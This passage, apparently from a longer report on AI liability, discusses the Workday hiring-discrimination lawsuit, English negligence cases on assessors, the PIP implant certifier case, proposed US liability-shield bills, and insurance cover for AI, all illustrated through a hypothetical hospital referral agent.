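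In January 2024 the four remaining claimants dropped their suit against the two contractors for $180,000 before any trial, as InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports. Both firms said they would have won. In the same month a Michigan court gave final approval to the state's $20 million settlement with a much larger group, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). As many as 40,000 people had been in the claimants' position. The state, which was the client, paid over a hundred times as much as its contractors to settle these two cases, but the sums cover different numbers of people and so do not measure each party's share of the blame.

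### The lawsuit against Workday

The main American test case on a software vendor's liability for AI decisions is still in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable under federal anti-discrimination law as its customers' agent, meaning a party to which they had delegated part of their work. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) called the decision a landmark.

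The judge limited this theory. National Law Review explains that a firm selling spreadsheet software is not an employer's agent, even if the employer uses the spreadsheet to filter applicants in a discriminatory way, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A referral agent that ranks patients is closer to Workday's product than to a spreadsheet. A contractor could make the referral agent less like Workday's product by having it only display each letter's main facts, but this would also make it less useful.

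Nobody has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the applicants' latest claims go ahead, including some California-law claims by people who live outside the state. In September the applicants asked her to certify classes, which would let a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to the law firm Duane Morris's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so one trial could settle whether that logic produces unequal results.

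Workday replied on 10 November, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday's three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It says applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

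If the judge breaks up the group, its members could still sue one by one, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few would find that worthwhile. The referral agent's contractor could make the same argument against a group claim, since each of the forty hospitals would have its own threshold and staff. Without logs, a patient may be unable to show that the agent ranked her letter, which is the weakness that Workday alleges in most of the 15,000 claims. She may not even know that there was an agent. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* cites experts who think that lawsuits over AI hiring are rare partly because applicants do not know that employers use it.

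### When can someone sue the assessor?

Whoever hired the assessor can sue it for breach of contract, up to the contract's liability cap. If the contractor hired it, the hospital needs another legal basis for a claim. The leading English case is *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought a company's shares after reading accounts that an auditor had approved, and it lost money when the accounts proved wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty, because the purpose of the audit was to let shareholders supervise the company, not to guide investors.

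The hospital can avoid Caparo's position by having the assessor address the report to the hospital and state that the hospital will rely on it when deciding whether to go live. If the assessor addresses the report only to the contractor and states that nobody else may rely on it, the hospital has little prospect of a claim against the assessor.

The blinded patient may have a stronger claim against the assessor than the hospital does, although she never saw the report. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. In an earlier case, cargo owners could not sue a surveyor who had let a damaged ship sail, but the court distinguished that case because they had lost only property and the passenger had been physically injured.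 An English court might reason the same way about an assessor who certified the agent without disconnecting the laboratory link.

Responsibility also depends on what the assessor agreed to examine. A French company, PIP, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. When a German patient sued, the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier of this kind has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the devices, though it must act on signs that something is wrong. The court left compensation to national law, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. If the referral agent failed, the contractor's ISO/IEC 42001 certifier would be in a similar position, because it also examined a management system and not the product.

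Regulators can punish an assessor even when no victim sues. Prager Metis, the firm that audited FTX, paid a $745,000 penalty in 2024 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misrepresenting the quality of its audits. FTX's customers were missing about $8 billion. The firm paid roughly $1.2 million more in a separate case over clauses in its contracts with many clients that required them to cover its losses. The commission treats such clauses as a breach of independence, because an auditor whose client will pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. AI assessors have no such rule, so a hospital buying an AI system should ask to see the assessor's contract with the contractor and check it for such a clause.

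### Protection for certified developers

Some legislators have proposed reducing liability for developers that submit to scrutiny. The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a licensed private body had certified their AI. The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give a developer immunity when a professional such as a doctor used its AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's specifications and test results, which no outsider would have to check, and must not have been reckless.

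Under the early version of California's bill, the blinded patient's claim against the developer would depend on whether a licensed verifier had looked at the right things, and she could lose if the assessment omitted laboratory failures. Under the federal bill, she would probably have to sue the doctor or the hospital, and neither could easily pass the cost on to the developer.

Supporters argue that developers will not invite assessors in without a reward. A narrower reward would be to treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which an injured patient could rebut by showing that the assessor never tested the part that failed. Developers would still gain from a thorough assessment but little from a superficial one.

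### What insurers will pay for

The caps and indemnities are worth only what the contractor can pay, so the hospital also needs to know what the contractor's insurance covers. Ordinary business policies long did not mention AI, so insurers and policyholders had to argue about coverage after an accident. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies, written by the insurance data company Verisk, that exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The clauses are optional, so two contractors with policies of the same name may have very different cover. If the referral agent's contractor has accepted such a clause, it must rely on its own funds to keep its promise to pay for injured patients.

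Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, and these tend to involve outside testing. The reinsurer Munich Re has for years guaranteed the performance of some AI products after examining them. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool first. AIUC, an American start-up, combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents and has outside auditors test agents against it. Insurers are not obliged to require such tests, and a general policy without an AI exclusion may cover the same agent without any technical examination.

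An insurance policy that depends on a measured baseline can lead to disputes. Suppose the assessor finds three misses in 600 urgent letters before the policy starts, and six in another 600 a year later. The miss rate appears to have doubled, but an unchanged agent with a true rate of 1 in 200 would miss six or more about 8 per cent of the time. The hospital should ask for a policy that pays when a patient wins a claim, even if no one can show that the agent has got worse. It should also ask whether the cover ends when the model provider releases a new version.
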